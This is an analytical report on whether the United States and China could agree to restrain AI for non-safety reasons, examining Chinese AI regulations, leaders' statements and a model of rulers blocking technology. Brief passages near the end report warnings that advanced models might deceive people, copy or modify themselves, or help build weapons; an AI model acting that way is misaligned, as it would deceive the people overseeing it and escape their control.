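# Non-safety motives for states to restrain AI development, and the prospects for agreements between the United States and China

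## The question, and the 2023 argument that raised it

Some governments may limit artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear accidents, catastrophic misuse or a loss of human control. Others may want to manage what their citizens read, calm anger about jobs, save money or hold back a rival. These reasons matter most in the United States and China, which are far ahead of all other countries in AI development, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI. Many proposals for an agreement between the two start from a shared fear of AI. In April 2023, a short exchange on an internet forum raised the possibility that rulers who worry only about their own grip on power might accept the same limits.

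### The exchange on LessWrong

That month China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had published draft rules requiring AI output to be "accurate and true" and to fit a set worldview, according to Huang and Curl's *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*. Some Western readers who feared advanced AI took the draft as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty against it. On LessWrong, a forum where many such readers gather, a pseudonymous user in China called Lao Mein disagreed, arguing that Beijing probably saw near-term AI as a threat to stability and meant to regulate it at home. Regulating nuclear power plants does not show that a state will give up its warheads. One commenter objected that regulating AI at home is at least some sign that Beijing might join a treaty.

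John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepted Lao Mein's reading of the rules and drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. If the Communist Party fears what language models may do to stability, American models should worry it as much as Chinese ones. It would then be glad to see Washington limit them. So if the United States offered to block large new training runs on condition that China did the same, Beijing might well say yes. China's leaders "don't even need to be motivated by X-risk", he wrote, meaning the risk of human extinction. His comment runs to three paragraphs and contains four claims that can be true or false independently:

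1. China's rulers see near-term AI as a threat to their control.
2. AI built abroad threatens that control too, so rules at home are not enough.
3. The rulers value removing the threat above what they would gain by racing.
4. Their reasons do not matter as long as they keep the limits.

The claim about racing has the least support. Wentworth inferred that Beijing would limit its own models in return for limits on American ones, because it would love to see American models limited. But almost any competitor would like its rival to stop, and the draft rules don't show how much Beijing would give up to make that happen. Wentworth also took the American offer for granted. In September 2026 President Trump expressed reluctance about further guardrails because he thought the United States should keep its lead, according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The argument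 therefore requires a motive for Washington as well as one for Beijing.

Lao Mein's main reply was that China wants to be years ahead, not at parity, and that "to tie is to lose". On this view, stopping in 2023 would have meant defeat, even though Lao Mein put the latest models from the Chinese company Baidu somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2019 and 2020. If this describes Beijing's preferences correctly, the two states are in a deadlock, in which at least one side would rather race than accept mutual restraint, and no agreement is possible. If Wentworth is right, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both prefer mutual restraint but each gains by advancing whatever the other does. Lao Mein offered little evidence beyond a local's sense of how the elite thinks, and another commenter complained that the original post had almost no sources.

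The other reply was that language models could not do much harm to stability in the near term. Anyone who posts on a Chinese site must first submit a real-life ID, so floods of machine-written propaganda are a small problem. But the ID rule does not cover what a user privately asks a chatbot and reads in its answer. Lao Mein reported in the same thread that OpenAI refused accounts with Chinese phone numbers and that its site did not open from a mainland connection, although clone sites kept appearing and vanishing. These barriers weaken the claim that foreign AI endangers the Party's control through what citizens read. They do not address foreign AI that strengthens an army or a spy service, but a government that fears this is worried more about a rival than about its own public.

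A user called ChristianKl then asked why, if China was set on winning, its regulator had proposed rules that would make large models harder to train. ChristianKl thought that the draft's demands on data quality could have ruled out models like GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that legal liability for a model's output would slow developers further. DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a Stanford forum on the draft, also noted that Article 7 governed training data, a topic that earlier Chinese rules had only touched on. The draft is evidence against the view that China will let nothing slow it down, but it shows less than Wentworth's argument needs. An agency responsible for online content may accept slower AI development as a side effect of controlling what models say, and the country's leaders may rank the two goals differently.

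A month later, Lao Mein's *AI Safety in China* (2023) extended the argument but also softened it. Lao Mein wrote that China would sign only a treaty that gave it superiority in AI, and perhaps major concessions such as American pressure on Taiwan to accept reunification. Yet "Beijing is hard to predict", and it might agree to a treaty within six months, seize private chips to build the next large model, or do both. In the comments, Lao Mein added that a government that thought the American fear of AI was a delusion would extract as much as it could for its signature and then continue its research in secret. If caught, it would have little to fear, because the Americans would be unlikely to restart programs that they expected to destroy the world. This counts against the claim that reasons do not matter, because a party that does not believe in the danger has more to gain from cheating and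 knows that a frightened partner has fewer ways to respond.

Both men assume that China has almost no safety motive, and in May 2023 Lao Mein guessed that only 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety. That premise also needs testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US research institute, links the founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about AI in the late 2010s. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese warnings about extinction and loss of control. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI has an interest in finding such warnings, and a warning from a scientist is weak evidence about a government. But if Beijing does fear AI to some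 degree, an agreement would not need to rely as much on the motives that Wentworth described.

### What a state can restrain, and why

Restraint means a deliberate limit that a state places on AI. It can fall on four objects:

- **training**, as when a law caps the computation that goes into a new model;
- **public use**, as when a company needs a license before it opens a chatbot to the public;
- **content**, as when a model must avoid certain answers;
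- **hardware**, as when a government bars the export of chips.

Wentworth's bargain required restraint on training. The Chinese draft dealt mainly with content, and affected training only through its data requirements. Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from this difference, since a government can strictly control what a model tells people while doing little to limit how powerful it is.

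A safety motive is a wish to prevent accidents, catastrophic misuse or loss of human control over AI. All other reasons for restraint are non-safety motives, and different ones would lead a government to limit different things.

The motive in Wentworth's argument is political control, mainly information control, meaning a government's management of what its public can read, say and ask. This motive most naturally leads a government to restrict content and public use. Such a government would see a small model that anyone can download and alter as more of a nuisance than a huge one that gives only approved answers, which it would consider harmless.

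Domestic discontent is public anger about lost jobs, electricity bills or nearby data centers. An elected government can lose votes over it. In a one-party state, where the government fears unrest, responding to discontent is hard to separate from maintaining political control. Discontent gives a state reason to limit the use of AI in certain occupations or the construction of data centers, but little reason to restrict work in military laboratories.

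Cost is a reason for restraint if each state spends heavily on AI only because the other does, since both would save money by stopping. In the United States, though, private companies pay for most of the build-out, so a limit would save the government little and cost investors a great deal.

Slowing a rival is the motive each side most readily sees in the other. Fudan University analysts in Shanghai point to American restrictions on hardware, including the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment and keep more of it from China. They also cite a memorandum in which the White House accuses mainly Chinese actors of copying American systems on an industrial scale through "distillation", or training one model on another's output. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish US think tank, argues that Beijing favors AI arms control because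 it is behind and because it intends to cheat while Americans obey. The paper supports the charge of cheating by comparing China to Germany under the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet Union. If the charge is correct, Beijing should prefer agreements that nobody can check, and negotiators could test this by proposing inspections.

China's lag thus supports two opposite predictions. Lao Mein inferred that China would refuse to stop while behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent inferred that Beijing wants to discuss guardrails because the US is ahead, as Lawder reported for Reuters in May 2026. Both could be right, but about different treaties. A freeze on all new models would keep China in second place, while a common limit on the size of training runs would stop the US first and let China catch up. If China expected to overtake the US soon, though, it would have reason to refuse even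 that limit.

The wish to keep powerful AI from non-state actors is hard to sort this way. Lawder reported that at the Beijing summit in May 2026, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed major software vulnerabilities, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Preventing a terrorist attack or a wave of computer crime is a safety motive, because it concerns catastrophic misuse. But every government also wants to keep dangerous tools out of private hands to protect its own authority, and it can do so while placing no limit on its own development. Two rival states can therefore agree to keep AI from criminals without restricting each other.

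### Talks, declarations and verified limits

Agreements come at three levels, and the parties' motives weigh more as the commitments become harder.

In talks, governments exchange views or set up channels to warn each other. States with opposite motives can do this while giving up almost nothing. China's foreign ministry confirmed a government dialogue on AI with the United States in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, the two governments added a channel for AI incidents at a summit that produced "no major breakthroughs", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

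Declarations state a rule without providing a way to check compliance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* cites one from 2024, in which the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government's signature on such a text doesn't show whether it believes in the rule, wants to look responsible, or never planned to do otherwise.

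Verified limits let each party check that the other is keeping its word. For AI training, they exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is one of the most detailed, and proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training. Wentworth's bargain would be an agreement of this kind, so even friendly talks and declarations are weak evidence that the two countries would agree to it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing would also regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it is skeptical of.

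### Why training and chips are the natural things to limit

A developer trains a large model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations.

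Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of measure, performs roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a hundred thousand of them would need nearly five months to perform 5×10²⁶ operations. Poleg estimates in *Frontier training power draw* that such a run draws over 100 megawatts, and in *The price of the frontier* that the costliest runs come to hundreds of millions of dollars. The data centers cost far more. The largest that Epoch AI knew of, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion.

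Developers can only partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI calculates that a training run stops making economic sense beyond about nine months, and frontier training should reach that length around 2027. Bigger runs will then require more chips, although a developer may spread the chips over several sites.

This is why so many proposals concentrate on chips. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but chips are physical objects with few makers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s in the world, with Nvidia accounting for over 60% of the computing power, and one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks these buildings through satellite images and permit records. China has around 11% of AI computing power, measured by electricity use, according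 to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's data. But chips are an imperfect measure of ability. The Stanford report describes a model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better data.

Restricting chips also creates a political problem. A treaty that limits training and an export ban that slows a rival would both restrict chips, and the two may look alike to Beijing. A critic of Lao Mein's follow-up post argued in 2023 that Washington would have to show that a negotiated slowdown was not part of its effort to suppress China, which it could do by verifiably halting its own progress.

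### Which evidence tests which claim

Game models can show which preferences leave room for an agreement. They cannot settle whether Wentworth was right, because the modeler assumes what each side prefers. Learning what those preferences are, and whether limits would last, requires other kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China's rulers see near-term AI as a threat to their control | Regulations and speeches; history and statistics on rulers and disruptive technology | Signs that AI strengthens rulers and that they know it |
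| AI built abroad threatens their control too | Rules and statements about foreign models | Signs that blocking foreign services is enough |
| They value removing the threat above racing | Restraint on training at home; terms offered or refused in negotiations | Refusal of limits that would bind Washington equally |
| Their reasons do not matter if they keep the limits | Past arms agreements between states with different motives; technical studies of verification | Agreements that collapsed when one party's reason lapsed; limits that nobody can check |
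| Washington would make the offer (Wentworth's unstated assumption) | American opinion surveys and the political record | A lasting American preference for keeping the lead |

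## What China's AI rules and leaders' statements restrain

Rules are usually better evidence than speeches of what a government wants, because someone has to bear the burden of a rule. The most informative cases are those in which China's regulator proposed strict rules, companies and scholars objected, and officials had to decide what to give up. This has happened at least twice, with the 2023 rules on generative AI and the 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate people.

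### The April 2023 draft and the July final text

The draft that set off the LessWrong exchange appeared on April 11, 2023. The final text, the Interim Measures, followed in July and took effect on August 15. The comparison below uses the translations in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws.

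| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; research and in-house use are exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
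| Forbidden output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, correction and a report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fines of its own; regulators may suspend the service |
| Services from abroad | No separate clause | The regulator may have other agencies take technical measures against those that break the rules |
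| Political content | Output must reflect the "Socialist Core Values" | Providers must uphold the same values |

The draft set a standard for accuracy and training data that had to be met, while the final text requires only an effort to meet it. Nobody can guarantee that billions of scraped web pages are true. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a history of Chinese AI policy by two Carnegie Endowment researchers, calls the draft's standard effectively impossible to meet.

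The exemption for research may be a smaller change than it seems. In DigiChina's English version, the draft covers research and development in their own right, but the Chinese sentence could also cover only those who develop or use AI products to serve the public. The final measures clearly exempt a company or university that keeps a model in-house, however powerful the model is.

According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published specific amendments, while large technology companies lobbied quietly. Baidu, which had opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users a month before the draft came out, was prominent among them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarizes an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute, also describes how experts shaped the amendments. Companies still lobby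 on drafts. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential firms succeed in changing policies at the draft stage, in an article The Star reprinted in February 2026 as *Move fast, but obey the rules*.

The Times also reported that the draft would have set Chinese developers back by months. Early Chinese models drew on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training text includes material from Reddit and Wikipedia that China censors. The newspaper said the draft required training data to reflect core socialist values. The published text required this only of output, but it also required training data to be accurate and lawful, which could have excluded much of the same material.

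Officials softened the clauses that would have slowed training and kept the one on political content. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging of innovation than the draft. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, was the second of seven agencies to sign it, which Singer and Sheehan read as a sign of the commission's growing influence over AI policy. Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

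### How a chatbot reaches the public

The Interim Measures devote one short article to approval, and regulators built most of the procedure afterwards. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed it from official documents and from interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through it. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, warns that the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and that the practice kept changing. The main steps were these:

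1. The company registers its algorithm in a system that dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. This is largely a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, the company makes a second, harder filing for the model itself. It submits a security self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for the workers who label data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
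3. The company opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Officials, or contractors working for them, question the model before launch.
4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. After launch, the company monitors what users type and what the model answers, and stays in contact with the regulator.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a registration or a license. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that many firms merely file their assessments with local offices, while Sheehan argues that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied, as a licensing authority would. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since the regulator can keep a model offline for as long as it likes. The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up.

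The tests follow a technical standard. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, in Bit Wise, reports that the May 2024 draft lists 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 questions and update them monthly. A separate set contains questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse more than 95% of them. This set and the keyword list cover only political content and discrimination. The standard does not require testers to try to trick the model.

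In practice officials often want more. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that put the numbers at 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Operators also had to cut off a user who asked three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

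To pass China's safety tests, a model must avoid the most sensitive topics while rejecting no more than 5% of the questions, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times. Euronews (2024), citing the same investigation, reported that a Hangzhou company's model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed only after some guessing. An employee of the company said the testing took months of trial and error.

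The standard became national policy in 2025 and took effect on November 1, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research center. It is a recommended standard without the force of law, but officials can make it binding in practice by expecting every filing to comply. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

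In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal described the same rules as a response to fear that AI could threaten Party rule. It reported, in the passage quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, that chatbots must pass an ideological test before release, and that authorities had removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in three months and officially classified AI as a major potential threat. This is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that China's rulers see near-term AI as a danger to their control.

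The number of approvals suggests that officials also consider the danger manageable. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the model filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications built on approved models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, 988 services had completed the filing, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The increase averages about 64 services a month, as many as the regulator approved in all of 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have lowered their estimate of the threat. A chatbot that mistakenly discusses Tiananmen reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions.

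China blocks Western chatbots, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), and the Interim Measures give the regulator a legal basis for doing so. Some foreign companies can enter through the filing system instead. In November 2026 Apple's AI service completed a filing that extended it to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Beijing appears to treat foreign chatbots like foreign websites, which it can exclude or admit on its own terms. It can do this without Washington limiting American models. This gives little support to Wentworth's second claim, that rules at home are not enough because AI built abroad threatens the Party too.

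### Chatbots that imitate people

On December 27, 2025, the regulator published draft rules for services that simulate a human personality and engage the user's emotions. The final rules were published on April 10, 2026 and took effect on July 15. They mainly aim to prevent dependence and self-harm and to protect children and the elderly. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.ai.

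One provision in the draft alarmed developers because it would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations. Most Chinese services use conversations for training by default and let users opt out. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* warned that the change would make the data almost impossible to obtain, and Singer and Sheehan predicted that the regulator would soften or drop the provision.

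China softened its draft rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information within the conversations, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It also excludes customer service, work assistants, education and general question answering, unless the service provides continuing emotional interaction. The draft required a human operator to take over when a user spoke of suicide, while the final text, in the law firm's summary, requires the provider to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

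The final rules kept other provisions or made them stricter. The draft let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's permission, but the final rules forbid virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors. Providers must give reminders every two hours to users who show signs of dependence. They must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Training data for these services must comply with socialist core values, a requirement the Interim Measures do not apply to training data. The final rules, however, drop the draft's further requirement that datasets reflect traditional Chinese culture.

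The rules led Tencent to remove the companion chatbots from its Yuanbao app on June 30, and ByteDance and Alibaba to set July 15 for removing theirs, according to Maynard in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*. In September and October, only one of the 133 newly filed services was humanlike. But the rules also encourage companies to develop companions for the elderly and to advance Chinese algorithms and chips, as Guo (2026) reported for the state press in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, Zhang Ying (2026) questions how well a rule for one type of service can work when a general chatbot can cause the same attachment.

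Protecting lonely teenagers from chatbots is a non-safety motive in the sense used here, and it is hard to reduce to information control, although content that incites subversion still heads the list of what these services may not produce. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that worry about AI and jobs has also risen sharply in China over two years, among ordinary people and apparently among senior officials. The Party is also concerned about the public's anxiety itself. Chinese policy now responds to several fears, not just the one Wentworth's argument relied on, but most of them lead to limits on what companies sell to the public.

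### What companies say about the cost

When the AI developer Zhipu filed for a stock market listing in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. It said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, and that it could face legal, financial and operational consequences if they did not. The Star, which reported the warning, notes that access to chips has been the Chinese industry's main concern. Companies also have a reason to mention every risk when they file for a listing, since investors may sue over one they omit.

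In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise translates, Alibaba asked regulators to avoid excessive control of training data and to put more of the restrictions on output. Officials had already moved in this direction in July 2023. The company accepted limits concerning national security, personal information and trade secrets.

Companies may avoid some of the burden in practice. Lawyers told Bit Wise that regulators find it hard to enforce the rules on where training data come from, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use forbidden data and hide it. Singer and Sheehan still think that Chinese AI companies carry "perhaps the highest compliance burden" in the world, but they add that regulators have spent three years streamlining the process to avoid damaging China's competitiveness. In August 2024, the head of the Cyberspace Administration promised to simplify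 filings and reduce companies' costs.

### Whether Beijing tightens control when it feels strong

In their 2025 history, Singer and Sheehan explain these swings by arguing that China's leaders reassert control when they believe the country is technologically strong, but loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they feel behind. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

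| Period | China's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | National AI plan, heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes; fines and investigations of technology companies |
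| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened rules on generative AI; delay of a general AI law |
| Crossroads Era, since early 2025 | At the frontier, after the release of DeepSeek-R1 | Weak; venture funding for AI startups down by almost half in early 2025 | Labels on AI content and closer oversight of DeepSeek, with a campaign to adopt AI throughout the economy |

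The theory fits the 2023 revision well. The regulator's first draft followed the habits of the Crackdown Era, and the regulator relaxed it after the economy had weakened and ChatGPT had shown how far China lagged. But the theory rests on only four periods, and other explanations fit some of them. There were few AI rules in 2017 partly because the technology was new, as the authors acknowledge. The crackdown after 2020 also hit private tutoring and ride-hailing, so it may have had little to do with confidence in AI. Growth also predicts control poorly, because it was healthy in the Go-Go Era, when control was loose.

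Events since the paper appeared in July 2025 offer a test of its argument. If confidence leads China to tighten control, it should have done so after DeepSeek's success, and in several ways it did. Mandatory labels for AI-generated content took effect in September, and the security standard followed in November. In March 2026 regulators issued measures on the ethical review of AI work, followed by the rules on humanlike chatbots. The privacy association IAPP describes this newer regulation as responding to problems well beyond content moderation.

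Approvals accelerated during the same months, and some officials resisted further rules for fear of condemning China to "second-tier status" behind the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Semafor. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that catching up had probably emboldened regulators somewhat, but not enough to impose many new duties on companies. Their fourth period combines confidence with a weak economy, so their theory allows for either tighter or looser regulation, and these events cannot refute it.

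The rule requiring consent to train on conversations is a better test. In 2023, when officials felt China was behind, they gave way on a demand that would have deprived developers of data. In 2026, after DeepSeek, they gave way again on a similar choice but kept the political requirements. Beijing protected access to training data both times, so feeling stronger seems to have made little difference on this point.

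This evidence weakens but does not refute Wentworth's third claim, that China's rulers value removing the threat more than what they gain by racing. In both cases China would have restrained its own companies while American ones continued. A government may refuse to do that alone but accept it if its rival does the same, as in Wentworth's bargain. China's domestic rules show that officials have not wanted slower training enough to impose it on Chinese companies alone, but not how Beijing would respond to an offer of mutual restraint.

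### Loss of control in speeches and in binding rules

China's leaders now speak as if they have a safety motive for restraining AI, though both men in the LessWrong exchange assumed that China had almost none. In January 2026 Xi Jinping told a study session of Party leaders that AI was as transformative as the steam engine and that China must not let it "spiral out of control", according to state media. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for measures to prevent loss of control and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI "always under human control". MIRI's published collection includes the July speech and older statements. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 about reckless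 competition among countries.

The January remarks deserve more weight than the speeches abroad. A foreign audience may reward a government for sounding responsible, and calling for a global framework commits it to nothing while no framework exists. At a study session, the leader tells officials what to worry about. But the Chinese state uses "loss of control" loosely. The draft on humanlike chatbots also committed the state to preventing "abuse and loss of control", in Geopolitechs' translation, though its drafters surely did not expect companion apps to escape human control. Xi's July wording is closer to what Western researchers mean by the term, because it refers to human control of AI, but it may also include the Party's control of the industry.

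China's scientists have been much more explicit about AI's dangers. MIRI lists Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao among the leaders of the safety institute CnAISDA. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI dates the institute to June 2025, but Singer and Sheehan say it launched at the Paris AI summit early that year. They find its claim of strong government support credible, so people with these views have some access to officials. Shortly before the summit, sixteen Chinese companies had made voluntary safety commitments similar to those companies worldwide made in Seoul in 2024. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to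 geopolitical competition and technological progress.

Rules reflect this concern much less. A February 2024 technical document told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. It gave no details, and Bit Wise found that the draft national standard published three months later removed the passage. According to ChinAI's summary of Zhang Linghan's interview, Chinese regulation of frontier models relies mainly on researchers' ethics and their "timely reporting to the government". It does not require regular attempts to provoke dangerous behavior from the models. California, by contrast, requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system exceeds human control.

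Automated driving is the one field in which fear of accidents has clearly slowed a Chinese product. In March 2025 a crash killed three university students in a Xiaomi car that was using its assisted-driving mode. Chinese carmakers had expected approval that year for certain autonomous systems and were preparing to mass-produce the vehicles, but regulators slowed the approvals, The Star reports. The motive was safety, and it had commercial consequences, but it followed a visible accident in a product that people already used. The danger that Yao and Zeng describe would come from models that do not exist yet.

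### Training, hardware and state use

None of these rules caps training compute or requires a permit before a training run. They affect training by requiring developers to use lawfully sourced data, filter it and label it, and by adding the cost of retraining a model that fails its tests. A developer can meet all of these conditions with a model of any size. The ethics measures from March 2026 come closest to restraining development. According to Latham & Watkins, they require ethics committees for AI work that poses ethical risks, and expert review for certain high-risk activities that affect people's behavior, emotions or health. These measures can delay a project, but they do not limit capability.

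Chinese policy promotes the development of AI hardware rather than restraining it. The Interim Measures encourage independent innovation in chips and more efficient sharing of computing resources, and the rules on humanlike chatbots also encourage innovation in chips.

Most state use of AI also falls outside the rules. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public, so they don't cover systems that the police or the army keep for their own use. Singer and Sheehan describe widespread government deployment of AI surveillance before 2020, and in 2025 local governments and state-owned companies hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets. A government might impose such controls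 because it feared the technology, or because it considered the technology valuable and wanted to keep it from rivals.

It is less certain how Beijing would receive a proposal to slow training itself. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of a newer article, Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, reports official pushback against the idea. It describes China's technology and policy communities as skeptical without rejecting it, and their reactions as similar to those in the United States.

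## Do rulers gain or lose from a disruptive technology?

China's domestic rules limit what chatbots say but barely slow training. Beijing might still want slower training if it expected advanced AI to weaken the Party over time. Earlier rulers faced the same choice with railways and factories, and some gave up a great deal of wealth to keep them out.

### Why a ruler may block a technology that would enrich the country

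A new technology can raise a country's output, which brings its ruler more tax revenue and gives his people less to complain about. But it can also make him easier to remove, and once removed he gets none of the gain. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) calls this the "political replacement effect" and uses it to explain why some rulers opposed technologies that would have raised output. A ruler's subjects might promise to compensate him, but he could not hold them to the promise after losing power.

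A group that loses income but keeps political power can tax the winners, so a loss of income alone need not lead it to oppose a new technology. British landowners put up with industrialization, which lowered the value of their land, because they kept control of politics.

A technology can weaken a ruler in at least two ways. It may enrich his competitors, as factories enriched the bourgeoisie, who then used their money to gain influence. It may also change where opposition comes from. A ruler normally knows which regions are restless and stations his troops there. After a big economic change, he no longer knows who has lost out, so he has to spread the same number of troops over the whole country, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed somewhere.

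In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α, and citizens then decide whether to replace him. His advantage as the incumbent is μ if he adopts the technology and γμ if he blocks it, where γ is greater than 1 because blocking keeps the old order in place. He adopts if

α × P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

P[ ] is the ruler's chance of staying in power, which equals the number in brackets, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. If the ruler blocks the technology, the term (α − 1) lowers that chance, because citizens resent missing the gain. The example below applies the condition to a technology that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1), with γ set at 3 for illustration and the value of holding power at today's output set at 1.

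| Incumbent's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.1 (fairly strong) | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Blocks |
| 0.5 (entrenched) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

Acemoglu and Robinson show that rulers block a disruptive technology when they are neither weak nor entrenched. A weak ruler adopts it because citizens would otherwise throw him out, and an entrenched ruler adopts it because he has nothing to fear. They also show that blocking becomes more likely when power brings large rents that do not grow with technology, such as income from land worked by serfs, and less likely when the workforce is well educated.

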